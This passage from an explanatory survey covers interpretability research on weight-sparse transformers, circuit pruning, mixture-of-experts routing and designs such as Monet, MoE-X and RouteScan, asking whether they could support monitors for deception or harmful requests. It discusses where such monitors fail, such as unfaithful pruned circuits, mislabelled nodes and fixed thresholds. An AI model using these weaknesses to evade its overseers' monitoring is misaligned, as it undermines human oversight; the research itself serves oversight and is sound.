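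This tested control rather than detection, because the researchers already knew that the prompts were harmful. A monitor would have to find that out from the concepts. The harm was also visible in the text, while deception often isn't. Steerling has eight labels for topics relevant to alignment, but they come from a model that read passages and judged which topics applied. A concept trained this way might recognise a discussion of lying and still miss a false answer that reads like an honest one.

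## Transformers with nearly all weights set to zero

Softmax units, codebooks and named concepts constrain a model's activations but leave its connections dense. An analyst who knows what a unit means may still have to trace thousands of weights to learn where its value comes from. A team at OpenAI constrained the connections instead, training small transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). The circuits behind simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, and the team doubts that anyone will train a frontier model this way.

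### Why few connections discourage spreading

A channel is one entry of the residual stream. In a dense model, every unit has a weight for every channel, so spreading a concept over many channels uses no extra weights. When the model can have only a limited number of nonzero weights, spreading a concept over more channels uses up more of them.

Suppose one unit detects a concept and three later units use it. Storing the concept in one channel takes four nonzero weights, one to write it and three to read it. Spreading it over ten channels takes 40, ten to write it and thirty to read it. If the model uses one channel, training can use the other 36 weights to improve predictions elsewhere. For the same reason, training discourages using several units for a concept that one could represent. A few overlapping concepts may still improve predictions enough to justify the extra weights, so weight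 sparsity discourages superposition but doesn't rule it out.

The features of a sparse autoencoder are rarely active, but they can still be connected to most other features, as *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note from the OpenAI team, explains. Setting weights to zero removes those connections.

### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After each training step, the algorithm keeps the weights in each matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if its next update is large enough to put it among the largest. Training starts with a dense model and removes weights gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In most places in the network, only one in four activations can be nonzero. Tightening this limit eventually worsened the tradeoff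 between capability and simple circuits.

The training text was Python code written by GPT-4 models, and part of it used simple, repetitive patterns. The team hoped these patterns would make circuits easier to find in small models, but did not test how much they helped.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the matching quotation mark. Another is to choose between ".add" and "+=", depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

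For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still do it. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The algorithm learns an on-off switch for each node, and switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text. It balances the error on the task against the number of nodes that remain. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

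A model's score is the geometric mean of the number of edges left across the 20 tasks, and lower is better. The team calls this score a proxy because a small circuit can still be hard to understand.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model therefore has to keep track of the opening mark while it processes the words inside. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

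| Step | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons in the first feedforward layer each read a channel, one for double marks and one for single marks | 4 | 2 |
| Both neurons write to two new channels, a "quote detector" and a "quote type" | 2 | 4 |
| An attention head in a later layer reads the detector and the type | 5 | 2 |
| The head writes the type at the last token, where it determines the closing mark | 1 | 1 |

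The quote detector is positive for either kind of mark, while the quote type is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The detector determines where the head attends, and the type determines what it copies. Suppose the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 6 and each of ten other tokens a score of 0. The opening mark then receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or 98%, of the head's attention. If its type is +1 or −1 and the other tokens have a type of 0, the head outputs +0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

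These 12 nodes do the task almost perfectly when every other node is frozen at its average. The channel that the head writes to also keeps its meaning outside the task. Across the training text, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The team chose this channel because it is an especially clean example, and notes that other channels are less clean.

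An analyst might not need to know the task in advance, because the circuit's two neurons and its attention channels have only 41 edges in total, including the nine that the circuit uses. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, a typical width in these experiments, a single neuron would have 4,096 edges.

### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and writes the result to one channel. A later head applies a threshold to this average, and the model outputs two closing brackets if the average exceeds it.

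This explanation predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among twenty give 0.1, the same as one among ten. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made the sparse model close a flat list twice. Successful predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence for the explanation than good performance by the pruned circuit alone.

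The bracket circuit stores a graded quantity in a single channel, so sparse connections do not guarantee a discrete code. A monitor that applied a fixed threshold to this channel would make the same mistake on long lists as the model does.

Gao and colleagues tested how much the strength of each node mattered by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, though the results were noisy. Circuits were easier to convert to two-valued nodes in models with more total parameters and in models with more nonzero weights, but more nonzero weights also made circuits larger. A designer who wants both small circuits and two-valued nodes may therefore have to compromise.

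These circuits were among the easiest to explain. The team chose three tasks that looked simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's time, including some work to remove leftover nodes by hand. Even so, the six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts omitted from the simplified account add another 1,217. The explanation of the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, is only partial.

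### Circuit size, capability and compute

In the main comparison, the team pruned a sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss (average error in predicting the next token). At any given level of task performance, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges. However, the sparse model needed more compute to reach that loss, and a developer who spent the same compute on a dense model would get a much more capable one.

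Gao and colleagues then varied the number of nonzero parameters from 0.9 million to 14.8 million, in models with up to about a billion total parameters. At a fixed total size, setting more parameters to zero made circuits simpler but the model less capable. With the number of nonzero parameters fixed, increasing the total size made circuits simpler and the model more capable. One million nonzero parameters are a tenth of a model with 10 million parameters but a thousandth of one with a billion. In the larger model, there are more possible positions for the nonzero parameters, and each unit has fewer connections.

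The average circuit size across these models ranged from several hundred to a few thousand edges, so the nine-edge quotation circuit is unusually small. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models. Training on more text lowered the prediction error but generally made the circuits larger.

Increasing total size helped, which suggests that larger sparse models could be both capable and readable, but the team had difficulty keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. For comparison, the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 124 million.

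Sparse models need extra compute mainly because of how graphics chips work. The chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights leave these blocks mostly full of zeros. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could recover some of the loss. The team also suggests combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts, which runs only part of a model for each token. But even a purpose-built chip would need extra wiring to connect arbitrary weights, so the team expects sparse models to remain less efficient. At the estimated 100 to 1,000 times the compute, a training run that takes one day for an ordinary model would take between 100 days and nearly three years for a sparse one on the same hardware.

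*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), a forum post announcing the work, gives the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which scientists could study. The researchers do not propose sparse transformers as a replacement for deployed models. In a note on kinds of sparsity, they call the need to train a special model "a downside of our approach", but accept it because the circuits are so clean.

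### Bridges to existing models

A sparse model would be more useful for monitoring if people could use it to explain a dense model already in use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connected the two with "bridges" before each attention and feedforward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and a decoder that maps them back.

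Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also uses hybrids of the two models. Some start with the dense model's early layers, then the encoder translates the activations and the sparse model's later layers finish the computation. Others start with the sparse model and finish with the dense one. Training pushes the output of both kinds towards that of the original dense model.

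The team tested the bridges on two concepts in four-layer models. In the first test, they gave the dense model a double-quoted string. They calculated how the activation of the sparse model's quote-type channel would change for a single-quoted string, and sent that change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model became more likely to write one, though the effect was weaker.

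These tests show that a channel in the sparse model can help find a direction that affects the dense model. The translated change could work even if the two models' circuits differ, so the tests do not establish that the models reach their answers in the same way. The team suggests building a bridged model for a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal, but reports no such experiment.

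### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

The comparison of circuit sizes depends on the pruning algorithm finding the circuit that the model actually uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained new sparse models on simple stories and broadly reproduced the main result. On two pronoun tasks, circuits were smaller in the sparse models than in a dense model. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and these were only modestly smaller.

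Drori then ran the algorithm on the nonsensical task of completing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. The algorithm can therefore assemble a small circuit for a behaviour the model was never trained to perform.

Some nodes also changed roles when Drori removed the rest of the network. In the pruned model, one node indicated whether a sentence was a question, which it did not do in the original. An analyst who labelled this node from the pruned circuit would give a monitor the wrong label.

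Another test used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun matched the gender of the first. During pruning, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by reading the second name and choosing the other gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right on 81% of sentences, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, so they had left out the method the full model used.

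Drori blames the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas the OpenAI team froze them at their averages. Zeroing produced smaller circuits, but Drori concedes that averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues provide some protection against false circuits by showing that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damages the model's performance. But they acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests, such as replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other text. Repeating the 16-fold comparison with a stricter pruning method would show how much of the difference remains.

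### Interpreting single weights

Pruning also requires choosing a task in advance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this by studying one weight at a time across text similar to the training data. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short rules describing those places. A rule might be "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

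To test a rule, the researchers restored the removed weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 1 unit above normal, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 9 units above normal, that recovers only 10%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which are both 0.9 here. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

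The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed on text the language model had not seen. The stricter test required a reliably high average over ten separate samples.

| Model | Weights | Passed on one sample (%) | Passed the stricter test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Python code | Sparse | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, simple stories | Sparse | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, simple stories | Dense | 9.0 | 1.5 |
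| Pythia-70m, general text | Dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models provide the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. By the stricter test, the share of interpretable weights was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models kept the same ranking.

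In one neuron that responds to numbers, each of the nine incoming weights had its own rule, including rules for numbers of one, two and three digits. This detail could help an analyst trace a mechanism. However, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no rule that passed the stricter test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules could not express, because the rules mostly described a token and its immediate neighbours. The rules could not describe a concept that depends on the meaning of a whole passage, as deception usually does. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

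### Sparse circuits without sparse training

Other researchers have looked for simple circuits in existing models, which would avoid most of the compute needed to train a sparse model from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix W by a product AB, where A and B contain many zeros, so each intermediate unit reads from only some inputs and writes to only some outputs.

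Researchers decomposed all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in the smallest GPT-2 into sparse replacements, then briefly trained the remaining weights. The resulting model had a prediction loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion. Pruning found circuits for four tasks in the sparse-trained model, but deleting them did little or no harm on two of the tasks, so those two circuits were not necessary for the behaviour. The decomposed model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks.

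The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse training than it looks, because only about 68% of the weights were zero and Yan and colleagues switched off the limit on active units. The OpenAI team's cleanest circuits came from much sparser models. The decomposed model also only approximates the original model that an analyst wants to understand, and the extra training may have moved it further from that original.

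In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues removed links between tokens instead of weights. They continued training OLMo-7B, an open language model, with a penalty on each token that an attention head reads from. The model kept 0.44% of these links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In the sparsified models, circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. Performance fell far less than it does with weight sparsity, and the model was far larger. However, the feedforward layers stay dense, so concepts can remain spread across their units.

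Some ordinary models may be easier to interpret than advocates of sparse training assume. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits made of feedforward neurons in existing language models are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. If so, analysts can trace some circuits through these neurons without changing the model.

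### From a circuit to a monitor

A sparse model could be simple to monitor. Someone could tell whether the OpenAI model was processing text inside a double-quoted string by checking the sign of one channel. But as with line length, the researchers could label every example automatically, which nobody can do for deceptive intent. The concept of deception might also be spread across many nodes. In a comment on leogao's post, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked how the method would extend to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

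A traceable circuit is also not yet a working monitor. Gao and colleagues did not try to detect any harmful behaviour, or compare a channel in a sparse model with a linear probe on a dense model of equal ability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that reading a model's chain of thought is immediately useful for spotting deception, while reverse-engineering has been less immediately useful. It presents sparse training as a long-term bet.

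## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

Sparse weights make a model's circuits easier to trace but greatly increase the computation needed to train it. A mixture of experts is sparse in a different way, and developers adopted it to save computation. It replaces a feedforward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. If this also makes concepts easier to read, developers get that benefit without extra computation. Units inside experts appear to respond to fewer unrelated concepts than units in ordinary layers. Knowing which expert the model selected reveals little about what a token means, but a detector that combines the selections from every layer can recognise many harmful requests.

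### How a router selects experts

A router gives each expert a score for each token by taking a weighted sum of the token's activations. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores, a step known as top-k selection, and turns their scores into routing weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where x is the token's activation vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its routing weight. Experts outside the top k have a weight of zero, so the model doesn't run them.

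Suppose a layer has four experts, selects two per token and receives vectors with two entries. The router's weight vectors for the four experts are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). A token with activation vector (2, 1) gets scores of 2, 1, −2 and 0.5, so the router selects experts 1 and 2. A softmax over their scores gives routing weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). If the activation vector moves slightly, to (2, 0.6), the scores become 2, 0.6, −2 and 0.7, and the router replaces expert 2 with expert 4.

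The selection is therefore a discrete code, although the routing weights and the activations inside each expert remain graded. A layer that selects two of four experts has six possible selections. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model that selects 8 of 64 experts, has about 4.4 billion possible selections in each layer.

Training tends to concentrate on a few experts and leave the rest poorly trained, so developers usually add a load-balancing penalty to prevent this. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the penalty, which averages each expert's routing probability over a batch of tokens and adds up the squared differences from an equal share. With four experts, average probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.27, while equal probabilities give zero. The penalty depends only on how evenly the experts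 are used, not on what they represent.

Mixture-of-experts models may run only 2–15% of their parameters for each token (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*). Developers can therefore add many parameters with little extra computation per token.

### Units inside experts

Herbst and colleagues compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense models, which run every unit for every token. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of computer code, parts of scientific formulas and simple properties such as capital letters. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They trained probes limited to between 1 and 64 units on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixture-of-experts models.

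Each probe's score was its F1, which combines precision P (the share of detections that are correct) with recall R (the share of real cases detected) as 2PR/(P + R). In the experts, a probe using a single unit often scored almost as well as one using a larger group. Probes of dense models usually needed more units, and they trailed the expert probes most when limited to one unit.

Extra parameters alone do not seem to explain the difference. OLMoE has about as many total parameters as the dense OLMo-7B but uses about a seventh as many for each token, and its single units still gave better probes. However, Herbst and colleagues used existing models, so differences in training could also have contributed.

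Models with sparser routing had cleaner units. Mixtral-8x7B, which selects two of its eight experts, scored higher than the dense models but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128. The earlier superposition experiments suggest a reason, because units in those small networks mixed more concepts when each concept was rare. Suppose a concept occurs in one token in 1,000, and the router always sends those tokens to the same expert. If that expert processes a quarter of all tokens, the concept occurs in 0.4% of the tokens it receives. If it processes a sixteenth, the figure is 1.6%. Sparser routing can make a concept more common within an expert, and training may then be more likely to produce a separate unit for it.

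The method may exaggerate the experts' advantage. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported only the best probe, chosen from 32 layers in OLMo-7B but from 1,024 experts in OLMoE. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent it. An average OLMoE expert receives 625 of the 5,000 tokens, and only a quarter of these, about 156, were used for testing. Small test sets give noisy scores, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

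If every probe had a true accuracy of 80%, with independent errors, the best of 32 probes, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 82%, and the best of 1,024 probes, each tested on 156 tokens, would score about 90%. Choosing the expert on separate data would remove this advantage, but Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set. A similar selection effect could inflate the trend towards cleaner units with sparser routing, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to choose from and Mixtral only 256.

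Keeping only the routed tokens can also inflate F1. Suppose the router sends an expert 600 tokens with the concept and 30 without it. A rule that labels every token "present" then scores 0.98, compared with 0.67 on the original balanced sample. A high score could therefore reflect how the router sorted the tokens, even if no unit in the expert represents the concept cleanly. A monitor that covered only this expert would also miss the other 1,900 tokens with the concept, which the router sent to other experts.

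A fairer test would use all 5,000 tokens and count a unit as inactive whenever the router did not select its expert. The basic finding is still plausible, because Herbst and colleagues cite experiments on very small models in which superposition also fell as routing became sparser. The size of the advantage in large models is less certain.

### Labels for whole experts

If an expert contains clean units and receives related tokens, a single description might cover the whole expert. Herbst and colleagues tested this by collecting 20 passages in which an expert contributed most to the residual stream. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from these passages, and a language model then used the label to distinguish ten new passages in which the expert was active from ten others. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

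The experts' labels mostly described narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in scientific formulas, and another completes the rules of role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in tasks like these, and that descriptions such as "biology" or "code" are too broad.

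They also wrote sentences in which a labelled expert should raise the score of a particular word. In most cases, the expert ranked first or among the top eight in its layer for raising that score. But OLMoE selects eight experts per layer for each token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The router did not select the same experts in 80% of sentences written for other experts, but an average OLMoE expert goes unselected for 87.5% of tokens anyway. The router consistently selected the experts for the sentences written for them, which is more informative.

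Like the study of softmax units, these tests concentrate on the strongest effects, so they may miss other things that an expert does.

### Unrelated features behind one expert

Lasy and colleagues studied when the router selects an expert rather than what the expert does at its strongest. They used sparse autoencoders to break activations into features, then found the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. A language model described the features, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

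An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. The features of an expert with a single topic would fall into one group, and a random assortment would fall into about 17. The experts are therefore more coherent than a random assortment but far from having one topic each. One expert, for example, responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs". The figure of 17 assumes groups of equal size, and unequal groups would lower it and bring the real experts closer to chance.

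Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. First, concepts that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as they can share units in an ordinary layer. For example, a token about cooking seldom needs the expert's ability to process C++ code.

The other reason is load balancing. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 tokens from recipes, and the router must send each token to two of four experts while using all four equally. Every expert then receives 500 recipe tokens, so none can specialize in cooking. If the next batch consists of legal documents, every expert receives some of those too. This argument is stronger for small batches. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, enough to cover many topics, so load balancing may explain less of the mixing in that model unless its developers balanced smaller groups of tokens separately.

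Some experts are clearly associated with a subject. Lasy and colleagues cite studies in which particular experts responded mainly to one language, or in which switching off a few experts changed whether a model refused harmful requests. They reply that an expert can take part in a behaviour without being limited to it. For example, an expert that often processes Spanish may still mostly process other text.

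### How well descriptions predict routing

Lasy and colleagues used the features to write better descriptions. For each of an expert's 45 most predictive features, they collected passages where the feature was active, including some where the router selected the expert and some where it did not. A language model compared the passages and described when the router would select the expert. Another model used the description to predict the router's choices on new text, 15% of which involved the expert.

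The table compares the F1 scores of these descriptions with those of simpler methods. The third row comes from the researchers' rerun of Herbst and colleagues' labelling method.

| Basis for predicting the expert's selection | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict selection | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label from the passages with the largest contributions | 0.38 | 0.31 |
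| Description from sparse features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The scores above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported came from an easier test, with equal numbers of positive and negative passages. Always predicting that the expert is selected gives an F1 of 0.67 on such a test. Suppose a label detects 80% of an expert's passages and wrongly accepts 20% of the others. Its F1 is 0.80 when half the passages involve the expert but 0.55 when 15% do. The two teams also used different instructions for judging a match. Even so, 19% of the OLMoE labels in the rerun were so narrow that they scored zero, which is a real problem.

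The best descriptions are still unreliable. On gpt-oss-20b, a version of the method identified 64% of the passages involving an expert, and 47% of its positive predictions were correct. A monitor that relied on such a description would often be wrong about why the router selected the expert.

### Routing as a by-product of the activations

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of the router. Because the router only takes weighted sums, two tokens with similar activation vectors must get similar scores. If P is the router's table of weights, then

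‖Px₁ − Px₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that the router can stretch any vector. The reverse does not hold, because two very different vectors can also get similar scores. Wang and colleagues confirmed both patterns in five models. The experts' apparent specialisms therefore come from how the model arranges its activations, and the router can discard some of the distinctions that the activations contain.

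A load-balancing penalty can make the router discard more information. If all the tokens in a batch share a direction in their activations, that direction pushes them towards the same experts, so the penalty trains the router to ignore it. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in later layers of gpt-oss-20b, but not in models whose developers balanced the experts without such a penalty. A linear probe on the activations could still detect a concept along a direction that the router ignored.

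To see how routing changes between texts, they also ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by 60 language models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same question by different writing models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different questions by one writing model. The writing model's style apparently affected routing as much as the mathematical content did.

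In later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them. Their routing diverged only when the model began to answer, and experts it had used little during reading became important. Wang and colleagues suspect that the routing was similar because the later layers were preparing the opening of the answer, which is much the same for every prompt. They did not find a comparable effect in ERNIE, a model without the same reasoning format. In another model, pairs of related prompts also produced almost identical routing, which sometimes diverged during the answers.

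### Clean units and mixed experts

The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Herbst and colleagues probed units inside an expert, while Lasy and colleagues tried to explain the router's choice. A single expert could contain one unit that responds only to spices and another that responds only to C++ directives. A monitor could tell the two concepts apart by reading those units, but not from the router's choice of expert alone. Lasy and colleagues make the same distinction, and argue that routing itself makes unrelated concepts more likely to share an expert.

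These results are harder to reconcile with the claim that a whole expert has one describable task. The researchers may disagree partly because they define similarity differently. An expert that completes phrases after "and" performs one operation, but the features that predict its selection could come from recipes, contracts and news reports, so sorting them by topic would make the expert look incoherent. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that need similar processing. Such grouping might explain some of the mixtures, but spices and C++ directives have no obvious processing in common.

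A monitor could also look at which experts are selected together. If two experts each handle ten unrelated concepts but have only one in common, the selection of both suggests that this concept is present. Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations, or the sequence of experts that a token passes through, may be easier to interpret than single experts.

None of this shows that experts represent deception cleanly. The 58 concepts in the probing study mostly concerned grammar and format, so they provide little evidence about whether deceptive intent would have its own unit.

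### Monet: a quarter of a million experts

If experts mix topics because there are too few of them, one remedy is to add many more. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built language models with 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing them all separately would take too much memory, so Monet assembles each expert from two parts, one from each of two lists of 512. The number of stored parts therefore grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

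Many of the experts seemed to have narrow meanings. One responded to US states and another to cartilage. Two responded to "Bay", one in place names such as "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". By contrast, Park and colleagues found no OLMoE expert whose routing probability was at least twice as high for one academic subject as for any other.

They also removed experts associated with a subject and measured what the model lost. Removing the experts for one programming language lowered the model's success rate in that language by 9 to 31 percentage points, but lowered its average in other languages by less than 2 points. In another test, they removed the 4.1% of experts whose use was most correlated with toxic text. The probability of toxic output on provocative prompts fell from 93% to 77%, with no loss in average benchmark performance. Removing 14.4% lowered it to 56% and reduced the benchmark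 average from 47.8% to 46.7%. The routing evidently carried some information about toxicity, but removing 4.1% of experts left most of the toxic behaviour in place.

Monet performed slightly worse than dense models of about the same total size. The better of its two versions averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks at 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 48.4% for a dense model with 1.3 billion. At about 4 billion parameters, the scores were 51.1% and 52.0%, and the gap widened to 1.7 points when the prompt included worked examples.

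Comparing Monet with a dense model is generous to Monet, because a developer could choose an ordinary mixture of experts instead. OLMoE, which uses about 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters per token, scored 50.2% after training on the same amount of text as Monet. This comparison is rough because the training data differed. Monet also computes with all its stored parts for every token, so it gives up the saving in computation that made mixtures of experts attractive.

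### MoE-X: fewer active units

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed MoE-X, which keeps a small number of experts and tries to make the units inside them easier to interpret. Each expert uses ReLU, which sets many activations to exactly zero. The router favours the experts likely to have the fewest active units. It estimates each expert's share of active units from the average and spread of that expert's weights, which avoids running every expert.

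They tested the design on transcripts of chess games, where the board position provides a known set of facts for the model to represent. Coverage measures how well the best single unit detects each fact, averaged over many facts. Reconstruction measures how well the units together reveal the position. All the models in the table used about the same number of parameters per token.

| Design | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
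|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model with GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense model with softmax linear units | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, higher-scoring version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture of experts had clearly higher readability scores than the dense model, with no loss in prediction. This supports Herbst and colleagues' finding with another method and a known set of facts. MoE-X improved reconstruction further but barely changed coverage, and most of its gain came from ReLU rather than the new router. Monet and softmax linear units, both designed to be readable, scored below the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's shared parts stop its experts from working independently.

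MoE-X had mixed effects on how well language models predicted text, as measured by perplexity, a form of prediction error for which lower is better. On one collection of web text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size. The larger version did better than its counterpart, at 14.8 against 15.4, but was slightly worse on two of three other collections. These models were similar in scale to GPT-2, so the results are weak evidence of how MoE-X would affect prediction in a current model.

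### Cosine routing

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, changed the router so that people could inspect it directly. Their router places tokens and experts in the same 64-dimensional space and selects the experts with the highest cosine similarity to the token. An expert's position then indicates which tokens will use it. Each expert is a single unit that reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another to it.

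The researchers examined the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promoted most strongly. About 15% of the experts had a clear single topic, such as European capitals or words like "before" and "after". Another 65% were moderately polysemantic, and the rest mostly handled very common tokens or converted one kind of word into another. So even an expert with only one unit may not represent a single concept.

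Some of the clear labels predicted the effect of blocking an expert. Blocking one labelled for words about time reduced the probability of such words by 34%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But blocking experts labelled for numbers or connecting words did almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts.

The model with cosine routing had a perplexity of 33.9, compared with 32.8 for a version with an ordinary router. Ternovtsii and Bilak could also steer the ordinary version by changing its routing, so their design helps mainly by making experts easier to find. All their models had fewer than 85 million parameters. Steering was weaker for military and legal language than for most other subjects, and they caution that safety-relevant content may be spread across more experts.

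In Monet, MoE-X and cosine routing, training determines which concepts the experts represent. A developer could instead assign a subject to an expert in advance, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does by moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts.

### Detecting harmful requests from routing

A monitor may not need to know what each expert represents. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on how heavily a model uses each expert while reading a prompt, so that an outside auditor could check for harmful requests without seeing users' messages. It therefore measures each expert's use by counting the threads, or small units of work, that the graphics chip runs for that expert. This count rises in proportion to the number of tokens the router sends to the expert.

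RouteScan converts the counts into each expert's share of its layer's total and adds four statistics per layer describing how widely the counts are spread across experts. For OLMoE, this gives 1,088 numbers per prompt. It then selects the numbers that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts most consistently across several datasets and combines them in a weighted sum. This is essentially a linear probe applied to routing instead of activations.

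Lv and colleagues tested the detector on four open models, each time holding back one collection of harmful prompts from training. For every harmful prompt, they wrote a harmless one with the same structure by replacing the dangerous words. A random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 91.9–99.9% of the time, depending on the model, chip and collection. At a fixed threshold, the detector classified 85–98% of prompts correctly. It also worked on most prompts that disguised a harmful request in unfamiliar ways, though accuracy fell to 85% in the weakest case.

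These results fit the finding that single experts are poor labels, because a weighted sum can combine many weak signals even if each expert's share of the work is only weakly related to harm. The detector doesn't identify which harmful concept is present, and it may partly rely on the dangerous words that distinguish the paired prompts. Its scores also don't show whether routing reveals harm better than the activations from which the router computes it.

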